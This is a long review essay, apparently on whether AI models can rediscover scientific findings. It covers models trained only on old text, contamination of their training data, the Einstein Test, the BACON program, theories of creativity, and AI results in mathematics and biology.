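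Even with that knowledge, the newer models did not match the original paper's score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye also report that a model given the paper's text still fell short. If the test required only a written hypothesis, a model could get a perfect score by remembering the paper. Contamination helped less here because the model also had to make the method work, but a low score doesn't show whether the model lacked the idea or failed to carry it out.

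## Models trained only on old text

The strictest way to keep an answer out of a model is to train one from scratch using only text older than the discovery. Tshitoyan and colleagues did this with Word2vec, and a few groups have now done it with language models, using text from before 1900, 1914 or 1931. The researchers choose the training text themselves, so they don't have to trust a company's cutoff date, as they would with an ordinary model.

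### General relativity from a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, described the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this could test for artificial general intelligence, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*.

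The choice of cutoff year greatly affects how much of a discovery is left for the model to make. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same effects inside a small closed room. A model with a 1911 cutoff could be trained on both. It would still have to work out that matter curves space and time, and find the equations that describe how, which took Einstein about four more years and a mathematician's help.

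In May 2026 five researchers proposed a more formal procedure, the Einstein Test:

1. The developers give a testing team the system's design and training procedure.
2. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough that the system has not seen.
3. The committee compiles the knowledge available before the breakthrough, and nothing later. The system can train on this collection and consult it during the test.
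4. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without drawing attention to facts that only hindsight shows to be important.
5. The system can ask for experimental results. A team of experts supplies them if scientists of the period could have obtained them. Otherwise, the system can design a different experiment, and the team has it carried out.
6. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

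The fifth condition distinguishes the proposal from most rediscovery tests, which give the model all its information at the start. The pass mark is also much stricter than a Matched Score, which gives credit for a single key point. The proposal leaves a lot undecided, including the limits on time and computing and the number of breakthroughs a system would have to reproduce. It also treats Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails as a promising early example, though the Imperial team's 2023 paper already contained much of the answer.

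### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on text from before 1900. Hla wanted to see whether it could come up with quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. The prompts described observations that physicists of the time could make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

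In one answer about the photoelectric effect, the model suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Zhang considers this close to Einstein's 1905 proposal that light delivers its energy in packets, or quanta. But the important part of Einstein's proposal was that the energy of each packet depends on the light's frequency, which explains why brighter light knocks out more electrons without giving each one more energy. Independent pulses alone don't explain that. The model's training text could also have contained a similar idea, since the physicist George Stokes proposed in the 1890s that X-rays were irregular pulses in the ether, and Newton had thought that light was made of particles.

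For general relativity, Hla gave the model a very large hint, the thought experiment in which a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. Einstein did not have the underlying idea until 1907, so the prompt gave the model an insight from after its cutoff, even if its training data contained no later text. The fourth condition of the Einstein Test seems designed to prevent this.

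Even with such help, the model usually failed. 张 reports that it mostly imitated the language of old physics without understanding how the phenomena were related, but does not say how many answers Hla read to find the interesting ones. That number matters because someone who already knows the theory can find a suggestive phrase by reading enough answers.

A model trained only to continue old books also doesn't reliably answer questions, so it needs further training on examples of instructions and answers. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Language Model from 1913* that Hla's model learned to answer questions from answers that modern language models had written freely. Even if those answers never mention relativity, they can bring in modern words and ways of explaining things.

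### Talkie and the president in 1936

Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger model, Talkie, in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of pre-1931 text. One of its intended uses is to predict later scientific results.

To check the cutoff, Levine's team measured how surprising the model found descriptions of later events. Luo and colleagues used a similar method to compare Talkie with other models. They gave each model a historical event and its year, and calculated

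surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

Surprise per byte (about one letter of English) is higher when the text is less expected. For the basic version of Talkie, it averaged 1.14 for events up to 1930 and 1.61 for later ones, an increase of 41%. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, it did not rise over the same period and fell slightly for recent events.

This is good evidence that most of Talkie's training text is as old as it should be, but a few newer documents might not noticeably change the average. Descriptions of later events also contain new names and inventions, so their wording might score as surprising even if the training text covered those events.

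Some later information has leaked into Talkie. Luo and colleagues note that it can correctly identify the US president in 1936, and 张 reports that it sometimes correctly answered questions from the 1950s. Levine's team found that the dates attached to old documents are sometimes wrong and that digitisation can introduce errors and mix material together. A modern AI model also gave feedback during Talkie's later training, which could have introduced modern ideas too.

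### Counting the leaks in a model from 1913

Luo and colleagues designed TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters and a 1913 cutoff, to avoid these problems. Its training collection has 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from digitised books in Harvard's library. The researchers deleted later additions such as library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses. To teach the model to answer questions, they built every example answer using only words from a pre-1913 passage and a short list of function words such as "the". A modern model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people checked them for knowledge from after the cutoff.

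They then asked several old-text models about events from Wikipedia's timelines of the 18th to 21st centuries. Each question described an event without its year, and the model had to explain what happened and when. The strict standard required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard required only the detail. Google's Gemini judged the answers, and the test used 1,744 events that Gemini could describe correctly itself.

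| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events recalled: strict | Relaxed | Later events recalled: strict | Relaxed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hla's model | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

The leak scores probably understate how many later events are in the training text, because a model that recalls few events from before its cutoff will also miss most of the later ones that leaked. TypewriterLM recalled 6.2% of the earlier events and one of the 1,168 later events (0.1%). If it recalls leaked events at the same rate as earlier ones, about 1.4% of the later events are in its training text. The same calculation with the relaxed scores gives about 3%. The true share could be higher still, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents than an ordinary one, which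 makes it harder to recall.

Luo and colleagues traced some leaks to the way libraries date a series. The catalogue may give only the year of the first volume, so later volumes pass a date filter they should fail. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, for example, but a later volume mentions the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training text included later volumes of the House of Representatives' journal, which began in 1789.

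This error would be serious in a test on relativity because scientific journals are also series, and many that discussed Einstein's theory began well before 1911. A single volume misdated to its journal's first year could reveal the answer to the model, and a check based on wars, treaties and elections might not detect it.

### Can a model trained on earth-centred astronomy move the Earth?

Copernicus's sun-centred system is an appealing test case because it mostly rearranged things astronomers already knew about. In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a very small model (110 million parameters) to see whether it would ever suggest that the Earth moves.

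There isn't enough medieval text in English to train even a model of this size. De Bernardis therefore started with 2,851 general books from Project Gutenberg, some of them fairly recent, and removed passages about the Earth's orbit, Copernicus, Galileo and similar subjects. A second version of the model got further training on works such as Ptolemy's *Almagest* and Aristotle's *On the Heavens*. Each version completed 112 old-fashioned sentence openings 15 times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled the results.

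| Label | General books only | With earth-centred astronomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly states that it moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Clearly earth-centred | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| No clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Training on ancient astronomy made the model less likely to state either position and more likely to answer vaguely. It picked up the cautious style of the old texts, using more phrases like "it would seem", but not their doctrine.

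Some outputs described a moving Earth. One reads "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center", but it does not identify the centre as the Sun, and the surrounding sentences make little sense. About 94% of all outputs were only partly coherent. De Bernardis concludes that the model recombined fragments of language and did not form a consistent picture of the heavens.

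The model may not have invented the fragments either. De Bernardis accepts that the filter could have missed indirect references, and the version trained only on general books, some of them modern, mentioned a moving Earth more often. Aristotle and Ptolemy also described the idea of a moving Earth in order to reject it, so a model could produce such a sentence from an earth-centred book by leaving out the "not".

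De Bernardis also tried a method that needs less computing, further training a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same old astronomy texts. The share of outputs that used ancient explanations, such as celestial spheres, rose from about a third to 65%. Sun-centred answers fell from 21.4% to 2.7%, and earth-centred ones rose from 8.2% to 15.9%. But when asked to complete a sentence on why the Sun appears to pass through the zodiac each year, the retrained model still attributed it to "the motion of the earth", in old-fashioned prose. Further training on old text can make a modern model sound old without removing its modern knowledge, so it is no substitute for training from scratch.

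### Can a model find zero?

Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, used arithmetic instead of history, which gave them almost complete control over the training data. They trained small models on 10,000 sums with single digits, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10. They then tested the models on sums with zero as one of the numbers or as the answer, such as 3 − 3.

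None of the models learned to solve these problems, including models the size of GPT-2 that had first trained on ordinary English. Adding 64 sums involving zero to the training set raised the English-trained model's test accuracy to more than 60%, and adding 1,024 raised it to more than 90%. This model needed about half as many examples as a model without English training to reach the same accuracy.

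The result partly reflects how such models learn. None of the answers in the 10,000 training sums began with 0, so training favored answers that started with other digits. The models also had to answer without first working through the problem, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that written reasoning might help. Models also did badly when the researchers held out the digit 9. They did better with digits in the middle of the range, perhaps because a model can fill a gap between familiar numbers more easily than it can go beyond them.

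The English training text also included the concept of zero. The researchers removed mathematical symbols but converted most numerals into words, so "zero" and "nothing" probably appeared many times. The model had difficulty connecting that knowledge to an unfamiliar use of a symbol. This is a narrower failure than being unable to invent the idea, though MOOSE-Chem also requires a model to connect two known things.

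Llama 3.2 and Pythia, each with a billion parameters, also failed. They had learned about zero in their original training, but Zeng and colleagues replaced all the digits with new symbols, so the models could not easily use that training.

### How much a failure is worth

Old-text models are weak, mainly because so little old text exists. Llama 3.2 was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, about 35 times as many as Talkie and 170 times as many as the whole 1913 collection contains. Researchers can't make up the difference with text generated by modern models without risking new leaks of later knowledge. The available text is also poorly suited to a test on physics. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of the 1913 collection, and it includes no sources in languages other than English, although Einstein published in German.

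Luo and colleagues gave the basic versions of several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Guessing would get about 25%.

| Model | Last year of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hla's model | 1900 | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 77.4% | 51.6% |

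Modern wording puts the old-text models at a disadvantage, but it doesn't seem to explain most of the gap. On a separate test about everyday situations, rewriting the questions in 1800s style raised TypewriterLM's score from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered Qwen's from 66.2% to 54.0%, but Qwen still scored well above TypewriterLM.

A model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions was unlikely to derive relativity. Its failure is therefore very weak evidence about today's strongest systems, one of which disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. The failure also can't settle whether language models lack a way to generate new explanations, as *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues from the history of general relativity.

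Complete success would be much more informative. A model would be very unlikely to produce the equations of general relativity by luck, so the only serious alternative to discovery would be a leak of later text into the training data, which researchers can search for. A single apt phrase about pulses of light would be weaker evidence, because luck, hints or old theories could produce it. To learn anything from such phrases, researchers would have to fix the prompts and scoring in advance, report every answer, and use graders who don't know which prompts describe real phenomena and which describe invented ones.

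Failure would be more informative in a larger model, but leaks of later text would also be a more serious problem. A strong model could learn the answer from a single page of a misdated journal, which a weak model might not retain. Luo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as these models grow. For now, a modest result from just after the cutoff would be a fairer target than relativity, since a model of Talkie's size might have some chance of reaching it.

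## What a match with a published finding shows about creativity

A model that regenerates a published finding can look as though it had the same creative idea as the scientists. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The model had never seen the finding.
2. The model produced the finding.
3. The finding was creative when scientists made it.
4. Therefore the model was creative.

Each of the first three claims can be false. A knowledge cutoff supports the claim that the model had not seen the finding, but the idea may have been public before the paper came out. The claim that the model produced the finding is usually only partly true. In MOOSE-Chem's realistic run, experts gave no hypothesis a full score, and hints in the question or the number of tries may partly explain some of the partial matches. The idea behind the finding may also not have been surprising, because leading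 journals sometimes publish a paper for how well its method works. The Wuhan electrode, for example, combined ingredients that chemists had already used in similar reactions.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. A student who solves a textbook exercise may reproduce what was once a breakthrough, but the textbook supplies the notation, the relevant facts and the assurance that an answer exists. An early discovery program shows how much such help can matter.

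### BACON and Kepler's third law

Under Johannes Kepler's third law, published in 1619, the cube of a planet's average distance from the Sun divided by the square of its orbital period is the same for every planet. Pat Langley, who worked with Herbert Simon and others at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote BACON, a program that recovered this law from a table of numbers.

In *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, Miller and Banerjee (2025) rebuild the program and explain its core rule. If one quantity rises while another falls, BACON multiplies them. If both rise together, it divides one by the other. It adds the result to its data as a new column and repeats the process until it finds a column that stays constant. The table shows the search with modern values for three planets, using the Earth's distance from the Sun and the year as units.

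| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so the program divides them to get D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two to get D³/P², which is constant.

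BACON produced Kepler's law without having seen it. Kepler's discovery was creative, but few people would call BACON's rule for multiplying and dividing columns creative.

BACON's developers might reply that creativity is less special than people think. The Scientist's *Computerized Creativity*, a review of their 1987 book, says they see nothing mysterious in it, only the same kinds of processing that people use for ordinary problems. But Bradshaw, Langley and Simon (1983), in *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation*, hypothesize that creative people differ in how they apply these ordinary processes, because they work on vague problems and persist with them for a long time. BACON had a well-defined problem, to find a constant using two columns of numbers, so even by this standard it did the less creative part of Kepler's work.

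### Who chose the columns?

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, use BACON as a main example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence. They argue that making sense of messy information is central to thinking, and that programs which start with "hand-coded representations" leave it out. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ideas about what might govern the planets, including musical harmony and the regular solids. He had to work out that distance and period were related, whereas BACON's first version received only the data for those two variables.

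The law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it enters water or glass, is another example. Heeffer points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that BACON.4 received the sines of the angles instead of the angles themselves. This supplied much of the law, which is that the ratio of the two sines is constant. For centuries the main authority on refraction was a table by Ptolemy, which lists refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees for light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the last, and Heeffer thinks Ptolemy followed an old Babylonian method of calculation, not just his measurements. A program working from this table could have found that pattern and missed the sine law.

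BACON's developers had conceded some of this before 1992. Langley, Zytkow and colleagues (1984), in *The Search for Regularity*, say they want to find methods sufficient for making discoveries, not to explain historical details. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise present the step from data to laws as only one part of science. According to *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, a later version could also identify and ignore irrelevant variables, though people still supplied the list of variables.

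An experiment with people provides a better defence. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), 14 volunteers worked on numbers equivalent to Kepler's, without labels or any information about their source. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using search methods similar to BACON's. So finding the formula is difficult even after someone else has chosen the variables.

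Chalmers and colleagues argue that a separate program couldn't do the choosing and pass its results to something like BACON, because they think perception can't be separated from the rest of thinking. Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy Just Looks like High Level Perception*, defend the opposite view for reasoning by analogy. They treat building a description and comparing descriptions as distinct processes. The argument from a match doesn't depend on who is right, because even if the stages can be separated, a program that carries out only the last stage deserves credit only for that stage.

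A prepared research background raises the same issue. The chemists who wrote MOOSE-Chem's backgrounds had already decided which problem was worth solving and which facts mattered, just as BACON's users chose its data columns.

The objection applies less to the inspirations, because the program has to find them among hundreds of mostly irrelevant papers, which is closer to choosing the columns. This search is also much of the difficulty. The experts' scores were much lower when the program had to find the inspirations than when Yang and colleagues supplied them.

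### New to the model or new to the world

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it. She calls it historically creative if nobody has had it before. A child who works out, without being told, that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is creative only in the psychological sense.

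A match with a published finding can show at most psychological creativity, meaning that the idea was new to the system, because scientists had the idea first. That would still be worth knowing, since a system that never produces ideas new to itself will never produce ideas new to the world. But it is hard to establish what is new to a language model, because it was trained on trillions of words that outsiders usually can't inspect.

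Boden's other distinction is between three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combining means putting familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way.
- Exploring means working within an established way of thinking and finding something that its rules allow but that nobody has reached yet. BACON explored the products and ratios of two columns.
- Transforming means changing the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. General relativity did this by making gravity a matter of curved space and time, which Newton's physics could not express.

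MOOSE-Chem is designed to combine papers, while Chain of Ideas mostly explores an existing line of work. Neither task is trivial. For example, almost all of the many ways to combine 300 papers are useless.

However, Yang and colleagues' formula is broad enough to describe a transformation as well as a combination. General relativity could count as Newton's gravity (the background) plus two inspirations, the equivalence of gravity and acceleration and the mathematics of curved surfaces. The Matched Score doesn't distinguish combination from transformation either, since it counts key points regardless of how far they depart from earlier thinking. A high score on the chemistry benchmark is therefore evidence of successful combination, whereas the Einstein Test of Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) requires a transformation.

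### Can a language model make a larger leap?

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that current language models have no mechanism for the kind of abduction that produces new basic principles. Abduction proposes an explanation for something surprising, while induction finds a general rule in many examples and deduction works out what follows from a rule. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are getting good at deduction.

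When Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with a hypothetical planet called Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Einstein started instead by imagining a person who falls off a roof and feels no gravity while falling. Zahavy thinks an AI system would need a simulated physical world in which to act and run such thought experiments itself.

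This is a good argument that fitting data alone would not have produced general relativity. It doesn't rule out that a language model could propose the theory, since a model can also reason in text about contradictions and imagined cases. Zahavy allows that a model might identify the conflict between Newton's physics and the theory of electromagnetism, and could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even have caught the error that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's in ordinary conditions.

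Zahavy also says that some existing puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, already require an abductive leap. That leaves the narrower gap of inventing the right imaginary case and turning it into a principle. Most rediscovery tests don't require this. For example, putting nitrogen in a ruthenium electrode didn't require changing the basic principles of chemistry.

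Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, also find something missing, but they identify a different gap. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. They find examples by AI of the first two but none of the third. Even so, they see growing evidence against any fundamental limit on AI creativity.

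Shalyt and colleagues think the main obstacle is judgement. They argue that new ideas are easy to find in a large enough search space, but that it is harder to estimate whether an idea is practical, useful and testable. The best physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. They add that training pushes models towards the consensus of a field, while a revolutionary idea looks wrong at first to people who share that consensus.

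The MOOSE-Chem results fit this diagnosis better than they fit Zahavy's. The program produced close matches, at least by GPT-4o's scoring, but ranked them hardly any higher than its other hypotheses. The lack of new frameworks is weaker evidence, because physicists produce very few of them in a century and capable AI systems have existed for only a few years.

Shalyt and colleagues suggest testing systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where the answer can't be in the training data. They think that if a system succeeds there and on historical discoveries but finds no new theory of the real world, the remaining theories may be too complex or too hard to test.

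### The price of discoveries

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) ask how many new, true statements a model can be expected to make. They build on Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 result about why language models make false statements.

That result uses an old method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20 of the 100 butterflies in a collection are the only ones of their species, the chance that the next butterfly caught belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the share of facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how much the data leaves out. A well-calibrated model, whose probabilities match the real frequencies, has to give roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen. Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to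 be true. Because far more of them are false than true, almost every new statement the model makes will then be false.

Uzunoglu and colleagues change that assumption. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling whether they are true. Let γ be the share of the model's probability on the frontier that goes to true statements. Then

expected discoveries ÷ expected false statements = γ / (1 − γ)

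If γ is 0.5, the model makes one false statement for each discovery. If γ is 0.1, it makes nine. If γ is 0.9, it makes nine discoveries for each false statement, but ideas that likely to be true are mostly small steps. So a model that proposes ideas at the frontier will make mistakes there, and it will make more of them when its ideas are bolder.

The theory also gives upper and lower limits on discovery. Let μ be the share of facts that appear only once, α and β the lowest and highest chances that a frontier statement is true, and ρ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. Ignoring calibration and sampling errors,

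α(1 − ρ)μ ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ βμ

With μ = 0.2, α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the probability is between 1% and 10%.

To test the idea, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on the November 2024 version of a materials database, then asked them for the exact formulas of materials that first appeared in the September 2025 version. The prompt listed the elements, the desired properties and the crystal structure with the atoms' names removed. The researchers kept the training sets the same size but varied the share of examples whose set of elements appeared only once. As this share rose from zero to 100%, the success rate of one model, gpt-oss-20b, rose from 21.3% to 27.8% with 16 tries per material. The trend also appeared in a task about editing DNA sequences. It held when they kept the number of different element sets fixed, so variety alone doesn't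 explain it.

The effect is consistent but fairly small, since the model recovered a fifth of the materials even when this training included no sets of elements that appeared only once. The experiments also test only the direction of the prediction. They use counts of element sets, while the theory is based on counts of statements, and Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate.

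The trade-off appeared for unseen materials from the 2024 database, where discoveries and false statements rose together, but not for the 2025 materials. There, nearly all the model's answers were new in any case, and false statements fell as discoveries rose.

"Discovery" here means recovering a recorded formula, so this is another rediscovery test, and its results depend heavily on what the prompt contains. The success rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when the prompt gave only the elements, and rose to 56.4% when it included half of an explanation that Claude Opus 5 wrote with access to the answer.

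The ratio of discoveries to false statements describes what a model produces before anyone checks it. If a reliable check can remove the false statements, even a poor ratio may be good enough.

### New results in mathematics

Mathematics has such a check, and in 2026 AI systems used it to settle open problems. Shalyt and colleagues describe two cases. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, using techniques from two fields of mathematics. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Uzunoglu and colleagues also cite OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a construction in which the solution breaks down in finite time.

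The Jacobian case shows how simple the check can be. It concerns three polynomial formulas that together turn each point in space into another point. Their Jacobian determinant measures how much they stretch or shrink volume near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some other set of polynomials must reverse the process. To confirm a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the determinant to check that it meets this condition, then finds two points that the formulas send to the same place. The process can't be reversed in that case, because there is no way to tell which of the two points to go back to.

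Results like these can be assessed without a rediscovery test. The model could not have memorised the answer, because nobody had published it. Whoever wrote the question did not know the answer, so the question could not contain the kind of hint that a research background can. The number of tries also doesn't matter much, since the check rejects failed attempts.

A chemistry hypothesis is much harder to confirm. Someone has to make the catalyst and run the reaction, which may fail because the idea is wrong or because the catalyst was badly made. Even if the reaction works, the proposed explanation may be wrong. It is also hard to be sure that no other laboratory has tried the same thing, whereas mathematicians usually know whether a famous conjecture is still open.

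These mathematical results are historically creative in Boden's sense, so language models can produce ideas that are new to the world. People still deserve some of the credit. The mathematician Akhil Mathew suggested the Jacobian problem. The counterexample was hard to understand at first, and people later explained it geometrically and generalised it.

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from a set of axioms. Shalyt and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to detect when the axioms need replacing, as a new framework in physics may require. It also can't show where an idea came from. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

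The models behind these results are also much stronger than GPT-4o, the model used in the MOOSE-Chem tests. Their success shows what language models can do, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o's partial matches in chemistry were creative.

### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

There is less direct evidence from biology and chemistry. Experiments support Co-Scientist's hypothesis about phage tails, but the Imperial team had done them before putting the question to Co-Scientist. Its work on leukaemia is better evidence because the experiments came afterwards. Gottweis and colleagues had it propose existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. This is real but modest confirmation, since many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients.

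Anthropic made a larger claim in September 2026. In its new molecular biology laboratory, Claude agents read the literature and propose hypotheses, and human scientists test them. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), a system of 950 agents searched a library of DNA sequences and after 21 hours found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. Anthropic said nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Critics pointed to earlier research and accused the company of exaggerating. In a widely shared post, one biologist wrote that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. Scientists would still have to work out what the enzyme does and whether they can use it, so a new pattern is more a reason to run experiments than a confirmed hypothesis.

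The evidence for the chemistry systems is weaker still, since the MOOSE-Chem paper reports no laboratory test of any generated hypothesis.
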